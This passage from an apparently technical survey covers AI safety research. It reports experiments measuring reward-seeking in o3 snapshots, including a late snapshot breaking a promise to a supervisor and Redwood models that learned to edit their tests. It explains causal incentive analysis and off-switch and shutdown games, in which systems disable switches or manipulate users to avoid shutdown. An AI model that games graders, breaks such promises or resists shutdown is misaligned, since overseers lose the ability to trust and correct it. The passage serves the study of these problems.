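Researchers usually convert both rates p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting, because a rate near 0 or 1 has little room to change. The experiment resembles Kenton and colleagues' test for a utility, but it changes what the model believes about reward, not the reward itself.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified each version's target. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues think they trained this version less successfully, and point out that the original model already leaned towards the grader. Another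 possible explanation is that the invented documents make the grader's wishes more persuasive. Such a bias would affect every measurement made with the same documents, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute gaps.

The main comparison used four snapshots from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each snapshot, covering every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late snapshots, whichever party it was paired with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that later snapshots had simply become more responsive to what they read.

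A further experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it then needed to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

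The 87% is close to the late snapshot's rate before it read any documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made the snapshot honest, even though it believed its developers' leadership wanted otherwise. The pattern recurred in a task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models trained by Redwood Research, a safety research group. Redwood had rewarded any code that passed its tests, and the models had learned to edit the tests. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

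This is good evidence that the late snapshot's choices depended on its beliefs about the grader in tasks like these. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to vary with context, and on two sets of coding tasks the increase was smaller and less certain. Most of the tasks were short, and the experiments don't show what the model would pursue if it believed no grader was present.

A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model might have failed to recall the implanted belief while working, or noticed that somebody had implanted it. The researchers had to revise their documents and training extensively before the method worked. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a forum post from December, reports an attempted replication on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training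 may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have implanted the belief. Either way, it is too early to treat the growth found in one o3 run as a general consequence of reinforcement learning.

Measurements of a model's internals can provide evidence that its behaviour doesn't. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of the grader, and that suppressing it changes the model's behaviour and lowers its training reward. This is close to the evidence needed to show that a system plans using a representation of reward, but it doesn't settle whether the model values reward or uses its knowledge of the grader for some other end.

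### Which strategies training spreads

Reward need not become a trained system's goal, so researchers want to know when it does. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses the more general question of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses the training pressures on a trait as measurable quantities. The paper tests the framework on several models and training set-ups.

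An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If p is the share that do, the dynamics resemble the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

change in p ∝ p(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ is the average reward of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, and r₀ is the average reward of the other attempts. If r₁ exceeds r₀ by 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.001 when p is 1% and 0.025 when p is 50%. A rare strategy therefore spreads slowly at first even if it works better. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines this "rich-get-richer" effect. Because of it, a model's habits before reinforcement learning have a large influence on what the model becomes.

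The advantage also changes during training. Both kinds of attempt improve with practice, and the more common kind gets more practice. In a single environment, an ordinary skill can catch up while reward-seeking is still rare, and then neither has an advantage. Variety changes the outcome because a trick for one puzzle is often useless in another, while working out what the grader checks may help with all of them. In the toy model, practice in one environment partly carries over to the others. If reward-seeking carries over better than the local tricks, each added environment speeds up its improvement more than theirs. In simulations, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still overtake them if training is varied enough.

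This depends on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average and transferring between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. *Physics of RL* also assumes that practice at ordinary skills doesn't help reward-seeking attempts, which it describes as probably unrealistic. One reader replied that if reward-seeking only adds a layer of reasoning on top of local skills, the extra effort may not be worth it. The reader added that arithmetic also transfers widely, so a variety of environments should favour many general skills that have nothing to do with reward.

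To apply either framework to a real training run, researchers have to recognise the trait when it occurs, but models don't always write down their reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor of internal activity that detected signs that the model was aware of graders in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8. Neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading in these cases, so a count based on written reasoning would have missed them.

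A strategy's success in training does not determine how it will behave elsewhere. According to *Physics of RL*, a reward-seeker in a situation with no grader might behave well if it asks what a good grader would reward, or very badly if it was cooperating only to get through training.

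## Reading incentives from the diagram

Once a diagram has a decision, information links and a utility node, an analyst can work out which variables the agent would gain from observing, responding to or controlling. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define four such incentives for diagrams with one decision and give a graphical test for each. All four tests take the utility node as given, so a wrong guess about what the system pursues leads to wrong conclusions about its incentives.

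### Value of information

A variable X has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding. The size of the gain is the best achievable expected utility with an information link from X to the decision D, minus the best achievable without the link:

VoI(X) = max over π of E[U with X → D] − max over π of E[U without X → D]

Here U is the sum of the utility nodes. For the mouse on the ice, smelling the cheese is worth 0.75 − 0.7 = 0.05. The value of an observation is never negative when there is only one agent, because the agent can ignore what it observes. The definition doesn't apply to nodes downstream of the decision, since an information link from one of them back to the decision would create a loop.

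To test whether observing a variable X can have value for a decision D, the modeller adds the link X → D if it is missing. Observing X can have value if X is d-connected to a utility node downstream of D, given D and all the other observations. If X is d-separated from every such node, observing it has no value whatever the probabilities, and the link is called nonrequisite.

*Understanding Agent Incentives*, the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, has a procedure for doing this by hand:

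1. Mark the decision and every observation except X.
2. Follow the arrows forwards from the decision to a utility node.
3. From there, trace a path backwards against the arrows, without passing through marked nodes. The path may turn forwards at any unmarked node.
4. While going forwards, the path may turn backwards only at a marked node.

If some path reaches X, then X may have value of information.

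If an unobserved variable passes the test, the system may try to infer it from what it observes. The 2019 paper illustrates this with a dispute over admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Suppose two hypothetical universities both consider an applicant's choice of department, one to fill the right number of places in each department and the other to covertly skew the balance of men and women. Gender affects admission through the choice of department at both universities, but it has value of information only at the second, whose objective depends on it.

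### Deleting observations that cannot help

The tests for response incentives and value of control use a simplified graph, which Everitt and colleagues call the minimal reduction. To produce it, the modeller tests every existing information link and deletes the nonrequisite ones. If the fitness system from earlier receives both the step count and the walking distance estimated from it, the modeller deletes the link from the estimate and keeps the one from the step count.

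Several links can be deleted at once without lowering the utility the agent can achieve, because Everitt and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that uses only the observations left in the minimal reduction. Calculating the value of each observation separately does not give the same guarantee. If an agent reads two thermometers that always agree, each is worthless given the other, so a modeller using separate values might discard both and lose the temperature. The graphical test keeps both, because the same graph also describes thermometers that sometimes disagree.

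### Response incentives

A policy responds to X if changing X would change the decision in at least one situation. Formally, there is an intervention do(X = x) and a setting ε of the exogenous variables for which

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to some intervention on X. The intervention comes after the agent has chosen its policy, so it can change the decision only by changing something the agent observes. The graphical test is whether the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D.

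The university's grade predictor sees an applicant's high school and gender. Race affects the grade only through the school. Gender has no connection to the grade, so its information link is nonrequisite and the minimal reduction drops it. The link from high school stays because the school is informative about education and therefore about the grade. The reduced diagram has a path from race through high school to the prediction but none from gender, so race can have a response incentive and gender cannot.

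This matters for a standard called counterfactual fairness, which a decision violates if changing a person's race, say, would have changed the decision about them. Everitt and colleagues prove that race has a response incentive exactly when every optimal predictor violates this standard. Race has no value of information here, because the predictor already knows the school, and race is informative about the grade only through the school. A developer who asked only whether the predictor would benefit from learning applicants' race would miss the problem. (Hiding the school from the predictor would reverse both results.)

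The same graph can have a response incentive or not, depending on the probabilities. Suppose that half the applicants come from each of two schools, and that 80% of students from school A and 40% from school B get high grades. The most accurate predictor predicts "high" for A and "low" for B, and is right 70% of the time. If a student's race had been different and had led them to the other school, their prediction would have changed, so race has a response incentive. If 60% of students from school B get high grades instead, the best predictor predicts "high" for everybody, so race doesn't affect the prediction and has no response incentive.

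Also, the result for gender means only that some optimal predictor ignores gender. Others may use it. If exactly half the students from one school got high grades, a predictor could base its predictions for those students on gender without losing any accuracy.

### Value of control

X has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing how X behaves. If g is a soft intervention that replaces the function determining X, the gain is

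VoC(X) = max over π and g of E[U under g] − max over π of E[U]

The graphical test is whether the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. The path may pass through the decision. In the fitness example, raising the person's physical activity would improve fitness directly, while better tracker firmware would make the step count more accurate and so allow a better recommendation.

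Value of control and value of information often occur together, but Everitt and colleagues give two exceptions from the fitness example. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, so they are worth observing, but making clothes dirty doesn't make anyone fitter. If the system already knows the tracker's firmware, learning about the firmware's designer is useless, but improving the designer's skills would have led to a better tracker.

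### Instrumental control incentives

The 2019 paper called a positive value of control an "intervention incentive" and took it to show what an agent would like to influence. Carey and colleagues objected that this included things the agent cannot affect. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so. The 2019 paper had already noted that people may wish gravity were weaker but can do little about it. It also noted that diagrams are approximate, so a system might find an influence that the modeller left out. That is a good reason to look at value of control when searching for weaknesses in a design, but not when predicting what an agent will do with the influence it has.

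Carey and colleagues therefore introduced a narrower concept, which *Agent Incentives* calls an instrumental control incentive. It uses the nested counterfactual U_{X_d}, in which decision d affects utility only through X. X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy π*, there is a situation pa and an alternative decision d for which

E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

with both expectations taken under π*. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a later post on the Alignment Forum, suggest imagining that the agent makes its decision twice. One copy of the decision affects the world only through X, and the other has all the remaining effects. If changing the copy that acts through X changes the agent's utility, X has an instrumental control incentive.

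The graphical test is whether a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Nothing has to be deleted from the diagram first, because a path that starts at the decision cannot return to it through an information link.

Applying all four tests to the grade predictor shows how different they are:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
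|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | Possible | Possible | No |
| High school | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Education | Possible | No | Possible | No |
| Grade | Possible | No | Possible | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |

The predictor has no instrumental control incentive on students' grades, because its predictions don't affect them in this diagram. It would still benefit from setting the grades, since it could make them all the same and predict them perfectly.

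### A recommender that agitates its users

The content recommender does affect the world, because its posts influence clicks both directly and through the user's later opinion. Suppose it can show neutral or polarising posts, which get clicks with these probabilities:

| Posts | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Polarising | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Neutral posts leave the user calm and polarising posts agitate the user. The recommender therefore gets 0.5 from neutral posts and 0.8 from polarising ones, so polarising posts are optimal.

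We can test for an instrumental control incentive on opinion by keeping the polarising posts but giving the user the opinion that neutral posts would have left. The click probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the incentive exists. Polarising posts get more clicks than neutral ones because they agitate the user. If the user stayed calm, polarising posts would lower the click probability by 0.1 compared with neutral posts, but agitating the user adds 0.4, for a net gain of 0.3.

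The value of control over opinion is nonetheless zero. Value of control measures what additional control would be worth, and this recommender already produces the opinion it would choose. Even if it could set the user's opinion directly, the highest value in the table it could reach would still be 0.8. If polarising posts agitated the user only half the time, their expected value would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. That is still better than neutral posts, but direct control would now be worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A developer who looked only at value of control would therefore find an incentive to manipulate only in the recommender that is less effective at it.

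By contrast, the user's original opinions have no instrumental control incentive. The recommender might gain from changing them, but the posts come later and cannot affect them.

An instrumental control incentive doesn't mean that the agent benefits from its influence, because the definition requires only that the two expectations differ. If polarising posts got 0.9 from calm users and 0.8 from agitated ones, posting them would still be optimal, and opinion would still have an instrumental control incentive. But agitating the user would now lower the recommender's utility by 0.1. An analyst therefore has to check the direction of the effect before describing it as something the system is trying to achieve.

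### Why the tests work

A test is sound if it never misses an incentive: when a variable fails the test, no choice of functions and probabilities for that graph would create the incentive. The proofs for the four tests are short:

- **Value of information.** If X is d-separated from the relevant utility nodes, learning X does not change the expected utility of any action. A policy that ignores X therefore does as well as one that uses it.
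- **Response incentive.** Some optimal policy uses only the observations left in the minimal reduction. If X has no path to any of them, changing X cannot change that policy's decision.
- **Value of control.** If X has no path to a utility node in the minimal reduction, changing X affects neither the utility itself nor any observation worth using.
- **Instrumental control incentive.** If the decision does not affect X, then X would have been the same under any decision. If X does not affect utility, a change in X makes no difference. In both cases U_{X_d} equals U.

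A test for an incentive is complete if, whenever a variable passes, some choice of functions and probabilities for that graph creates the incentive. To see this for the instrumental control incentive, let every variable on the path from the decision through X to the utility copy the one before it, so that all of them are 0 or all are 1. The optimal decision is then 1, and the utility would fall to 0 if X took the value it would have under decision 0.

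Completeness is harder to prove for value of information, because showing that utility depends on X is not enough. If X determines the size of a prize that the agent gets whatever it does, utility depends on X, but knowing X doesn't help the agent choose. Everitt and colleagues found this gap in an attempted proof from 1999 and filled it by constructing puzzles in which the agent needs to know X. In a simple version, the agent gains 1 if it matches a hidden sign S, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and loses 1 otherwise. It observes a second random sign R and the product R × S. Neither observation alone gives any information about S, but multiplying them gives R × R × S = S. If the agent can't observe R, its best expected utility falls from 1 to 0.

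Since the tests are sound and complete, no other test that uses only the graph can rule out more incentives. But a positive result shows only that an incentive is possible under some probabilities, which may be as contrived as those in the puzzle. If agitated users clicked on polarising posts with probability 0.45 instead of 0.8, neutral posts would be optimal and the recommender would have no instrumental control incentive on opinion, although the graph would be the same. A positive result also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

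The graphical tests for incentives have a serious limitation for systems with broad influence. In a Markov decision process, nearly every later state lies on a path from an action to a reward, so the tests flag nearly all of them. The tests are most informative when they rule an incentive out.

A system may still affect a variable that it has no instrumental control incentive on. Suppose a recommender's utility is the length of a user's visit and does not depend on the user's opinion, but the posts that prolong visits also agitate people. There is no instrumental control incentive on opinion, yet the optimal policy agitates users as a side effect. Carey and colleagues similarly point out, in discussing proxies, that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if an incentive on another variable leads to the same decisions.

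The arrows must also be causal. Suppose a post fully determines a user's opinion. Then a diagram in which clicks depend on opinion can predict the same clicks under every policy as one in which clicks depend directly on the post. Opinion can have an instrumental control incentive only if it affects clicks, and data on posts, opinions and clicks cannot show whether it does.

### Several decisions

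When a system makes a series of decisions, the modeller can fix all but one of them or merge them into a single choice of policy. Everitt and colleagues point out in their forum post that both approaches have drawbacks. Fixing the other decisions means ignoring how they would adapt to a change such as a new observation, and merging them makes it impossible to tell which decision an incentive belongs to.

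*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proves that a test for value of information is complete for diagrams with several decisions. The modeller deletes nonrequisite links one at a time, in any order, and rechecks the remaining links after each deletion until no nonrequisite links are left. An observation of a chance node can have value of information if and only if its link remains.

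The checks must be repeated because deleting one link can make another useless. Suppose a gardening system reads a weather forecast in the morning and writes itself a note. In the afternoon it reads the note and the same forecast, then decides whether to water the lawn. The link from the note to the afternoon decision is nonrequisite because the system already has the forecast when it makes that decision. Until that link is deleted, the link from the forecast to the morning decision appears useful, because the note could pass information to the afternoon decision. After the deletion, the morning decision no longer affects the lawn, so its link from the forecast is nonrequisite too.

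The proof requires a condition called solubility, or sufficient recall. It must be possible to order the decisions so that the agent can choose the best rule for each one without knowing what rules it followed at the earlier ones. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions satisfies this condition, but some forgetful agents do too. The gardening system would violate it if only the note were available for the afternoon decision, because the best response to a "1" depends on whether the morning rule was to write "1" for rain or for sun.

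The test does not cover links from earlier decisions. Suppose an agent must type the same digit twice. The link from the first decision passes the test, but remembering the first digit has no value because the agent can adopt the rule of typing 7 both times.

Van Merwijk and colleagues apply their test to a system that receives suggestions from a person at each step, with the person's own policy held fixed. The suggestions can have value of information because they are evidence about the reward. The same holds in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the person also acts on the world. This supports the claim by that method's inventors that such a system has an incentive to learn from people.

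The theory is incomplete for diagrams without sufficient recall. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) studies a proposed test for these diagrams and proves that some of its conditions are necessary, but does not prove this for the rest. The size of the gain can also be hard to calculate. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) proves that computing the value of perfect information is NP-complete for problems with many decisions, so probably no efficient method works in every case. Computing the value of perfect memory is probably harder still.

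### Several agents

In a multi-agent influence diagram, every decision and utility node belongs to a particular agent. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) uses the example of an adversary to show how this differs from an ordinary influence diagram. The ordinary diagram represents the adversary's behaviour as a chance node with fixed probabilities, while the multi-agent diagram represents it as a decision that responds to what others do. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium rather than an optimal policy. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) develops causal versions of multi-agent influence diagrams.

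The single-agent tests can fail here because other agents adapt. More information can even make an agent worse off. Suppose two farmers would both benefit from agreeing to share the losses if hail hits one of their farms. If one farmer can find out before signing which farm will be hit, and the other knows this, the other will refuse to sign, and the informed farmer will lose the benefit of the agreement.

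Kenton and colleagues' condition is that the single-decision tests remain valid when no other mechanism, such as another agent's policy, adapts to the change that defines the incentive. The actor-critic system violates this condition because the critic's estimates adapt to how actions affect the state. Response incentives are easier to analyse than the other three because their definition already involves a change that comes after all agents have settled on their policies.

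### Software

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) is a free Python library that carries out these analyses. The user lists the arrows and specifies which nodes are decisions and which are utilities, and the library can then run the four graphical tests on a diagram with one decision. If the user also supplies functions and probabilities, it can find an optimal policy and calculate the effects of interventions and the value of information.

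Van Merwijk and colleagues added their test for several decisions to *PyCID*, the Causal Incentives project's library. Version 0.8.2 also finds Nash equilibria in multi-agent diagrams. The library removes the risk of overlooking a path in a large graph, but it can't check whether the user has drawn the right arrows.

### Incentives and intentions

An instrumental control incentive depends on whether the agent's influence on a variable matters to its utility. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) ask instead which outcomes are the agent's reasons for acting. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start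 the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car is a side effect.

An agent may also have several reasons that are insufficient on their own. Someone might give to charity only because the gift helps people, impresses friends and reduces tax. The formal definition therefore looks for a set Y of outcomes that would make some alternative policy π̂ at least as good as the actual policy π:

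E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y as it would be under π]

The set must be minimal, which excludes irrelevant outcomes such as receiving the charity's newsletter. The definition also specifies when an outcome is intended. Suppose a video recommender's user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which produces the longest possible watch time. The recommender does not intend that watch time, because it would have happened whatever the recommender showed. Ward and colleagues criticise an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner for implying that the recommender intends only this watch time, since it is the best outcome.

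Ward and colleagues prove that their definition of intention has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive. A graph permits an agent to intend an outcome of X if and only if a path runs from the decision to a utility node through X. They conclude that intention, as they define it, corresponds to instrumental goals.

The two concepts can still disagree once the numbers are filled in. In the click table above, opinion has an instrumental control incentive. But if neutral posts were also guaranteed to agitate the user, the user would still click on them with probability only 0.5, compared with 0.8 for polarising posts. Guaranteeing clicks alone would make neutral posts as good as polarising ones, so a set that also included agitation would not be minimal. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the recommender therefore intends the clicks but not the agitation. This is hard to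 accept, because polarising posts are worth showing only if they agitate the user. The definition gives this result because agitation is valuable only in combination with polarising posts. If agitated users also clicked on neutral posts with probability 0.8, the agitation would count as intended.

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version that doesn't require knowledge of the agent's utility. An investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. The two versions agree if the agent acts optimally under every such guarantee and switches policies only when it gains by doing so.

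The researchers tried the behavioural version on OpenAI's GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. This suggests GPT-4 gave its first answer in order to get the user to seek help. In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

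A third test gave an implausible result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The added sentence was meant to guarantee one outcome without changing anything else, but it may also have changed the model's beliefs or goals. Anyone who intervenes on a language model through its prompt faces the same difficulty.

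## Testing a design for an incentive to avoid shutdown

Developers expect to be able to switch off a system that goes wrong, but they can do so only if the system leaves the switch alone. An analyst can test whether it would by comparing the system's expected utility when it leaves the switch alone with its expected utility when it disables the switch.

Suppose a robot gets a utility of 10 if it finishes its task and 0 if the operator switches it off first. The operator presses the switch with probability 0.2, whatever the robot is doing. Before it starts, the robot can disable the switch, which lowers its utility by 1.

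Leave the switch: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Disable it: 10 − 1 = 9

The robot disables the switch. Nothing in its utility refers to survival, but it can't finish the task when it is off. (Later sections ask whether most other goals would have the same effect.)

In the diagram, a path runs from the robot's decision, through whether it stays on, to its utility. The graph therefore permits an instrumental control incentive on staying on, but it doesn't show whether disabling the switch is worthwhile. If the operator presses the switch with probability p, leaving it alone yields an expected utility of 10(1 − p), which is more than the 9 from disabling it when p is below 0.1. At p = 0.05, for example, leaving it alone yields 9.5. The robot still has an instrumental control incentive by the formal definition, because staying on for certain would add 0.5. But disabling the switch would subtract 1,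 so the robot does better to leave it alone.

### The off-switch game

Now suppose the robot's utility is the same as the operator's. Continuing is worth 10 to the operator with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The robot can't tell which value is correct, but the operator can, and presses the shutdown button only when the value is −20.

Leave the switch: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Disable it: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) − 1 = 3

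The operator presses the switch as often as before, but each press now prevents a loss of 20 for the robot instead of causing a loss of 10, so the robot leaves the switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proved a general version of this result. Their robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. Let U be the action's value to the human, with shutdown worth 0. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected utility of waiting minus that of the better alternative. If the human switches the robot off exactly when U is negative, then

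Δ = min(E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0))

If disabling the switch doesn't itself lower utility, the robot's numbers give Δ = min(8, 4) = 4. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This follows from the same reasoning as the value of information, since the robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by having Nature choose U and reveal it only to the human.

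The result depends on an arrow from the value of continuing to the operator's decision. Without that arrow, the agent learns nothing about that value from whether the operator presses the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the agent can then do at least as well by acting at once or switching itself off as by waiting for the operator.

Real operators make mistakes. If the operator errs with probability e in either case, leaving the switch yields

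0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This is better than 3 as long as e is below 5/12, or about 42%. A more confident robot tolerates fewer errors. If the robot is certain that continuing is worth 10, leaving the switch alone yields 10(1 − e), and the robot disables it once e exceeds 0.1. If disabling the switch carried no penalty, such a robot would leave it alone only if the operator never made mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

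The paper also models a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. With β = 5, the operator wrongly stops the robot in 12% of good cases but fails to stop it in only 2% of bad ones, and leaving the switch yields about 7.0. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

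Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and a correction occurs when the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore more attractive when the robot is uncertain and the human's decision depends on U.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot is most valuable to the human when its uncertainty matches the evidence. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more and accomplishes less, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

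The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the human and the AI system each know things the other doesn't. In this version, giving either side more information can make the system defer more or less.

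### When the robot's model is wrong

The robot's uncertainty protects the operator only if the possibilities it considers include the true one. Suppose a programmer makes a sign error, so that the robot values the bad case at +20 instead of −20. It is still uncertain, but only about whether continuing is worth 10 or 20. If it knows that the operator presses in the second case, its calculation is:

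Leave the switch: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Disable it: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 11

The robot disables the switch, and the operator's expected utility is 3 instead of 8. The robot treats every press as a mistake.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) raised this objection with a similar game. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, on which the off-switch game is based.) A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers expected utility by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, no strategy gives the human a positive expected utility. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores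 it.

If the programmers instead force the robot to obey shutdown instructions, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. The expected utility is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid situations where the shutdown instruction is available, it will, and the expected utility is negative again.

Carey also considers a safeguard in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts those orders. If the model fails this check, the robot obeys permanently. This can catch some errors, but not all. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the check and then performs the bad action indefinitely.

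Carey disputes the assumption that the robot's model is right, not the off-switch theorem itself. Operators most need a switch when something else has failed, and a faulty model is one of the most likely failures. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors, together with a design that gives the system no reason to remove the module.

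### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In the robot example, the only way to avoid shutdown is to disable a switch. A more capable system could also persuade the operator not to press it, or hand its work to another system that has no switch. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a formal definition of the shutdown problem that covers all these possibilities. It is a structural causal influence model with the path

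D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) models shutdown requests as "shutdown games". In these games, D₁ is what the system does before the human decides whether to request shutdown, H is the human's request, and D₂ is the system's response. S is whether the system and any others it has created shut down, and U is the human's utility. For example, a chatbot trained to prolong conversations could influence H by manipulating the user, or influence S by opening a new chat window after the user asks it to stop.

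Carey and Everitt call a system shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down: P(S = off | do(H = request)) = 1. The intervention do(H = request) means that this must hold even in situations where the human would not in fact have made the request.
- **Vigilance.** The system's behaviour leaves the human willing and able to request shutdown whenever continuing has lower expected utility than stopping, given what the human can observe. Unnecessary requests don't violate this condition.
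- **Caution.** If the system always shut down, the human's expected utility would be at least 0, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

A shutdown instructable system never gives the human negative expected utility. Whenever stopping would be better than continuing, a vigilant human asks the system to stop and an obedient system does. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution guarantees that always stopping isn't harmful.

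Caution prevents a system from making itself indispensable. Suppose the robot takes over an electricity network, so that switching it off would be worth −50 to the operator. A vigilant operator would then let it continue even when continuing is worth −20.

The robot that leaves the switch for an operator who never errs meets all three conditions. If the operator sometimes fails to press in the bad case, however rarely, vigilance fails, although leaving the switch still has positive expected utility until e reaches 2/3. Vigilance is this strict because even rare failures can outweigh the benefit of the good case. If the bad case were worth −2,000, an operator who missed it 5% of the time would lose 20 on average, more than the 8 that the good case contributes. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, which means that the human does at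 least as well as with shutdown even if their values change, provided that the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

A system could also shut down at the right times without following instructions. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates users into making the wrong request and then does the opposite. They call it shutdown aligned because it stops when stopping would benefit the user. But if the user comes to care about whether the chatbot obeys, its behaviour becomes worse for the user than shutdown.

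The definition concerns behaviour, so a tester doesn't need to know the system's goals. But it allows some forms of manipulation. A system that cured cancer and also manipulated people into giving it more computing power could still satisfy the definition, as long as people were better off overall.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises a reward subject to the three conditions. It is hard to implement because vigilance and caution are defined by the human's true utility function, and developers who knew that function could simply have the system maximise it. Without it, developers would need approximations, such as AI advisers that help the operator evaluate plans, or penalties for large and irreversible effects.

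### Which learning algorithms avoid interruption

The calculations so far assume that training finds the policy with the highest expected utility. Langlois and Everitt show that some learning algorithms don't find that policy when a supervisor overrides their actions, and that this can make a system easier to interrupt.

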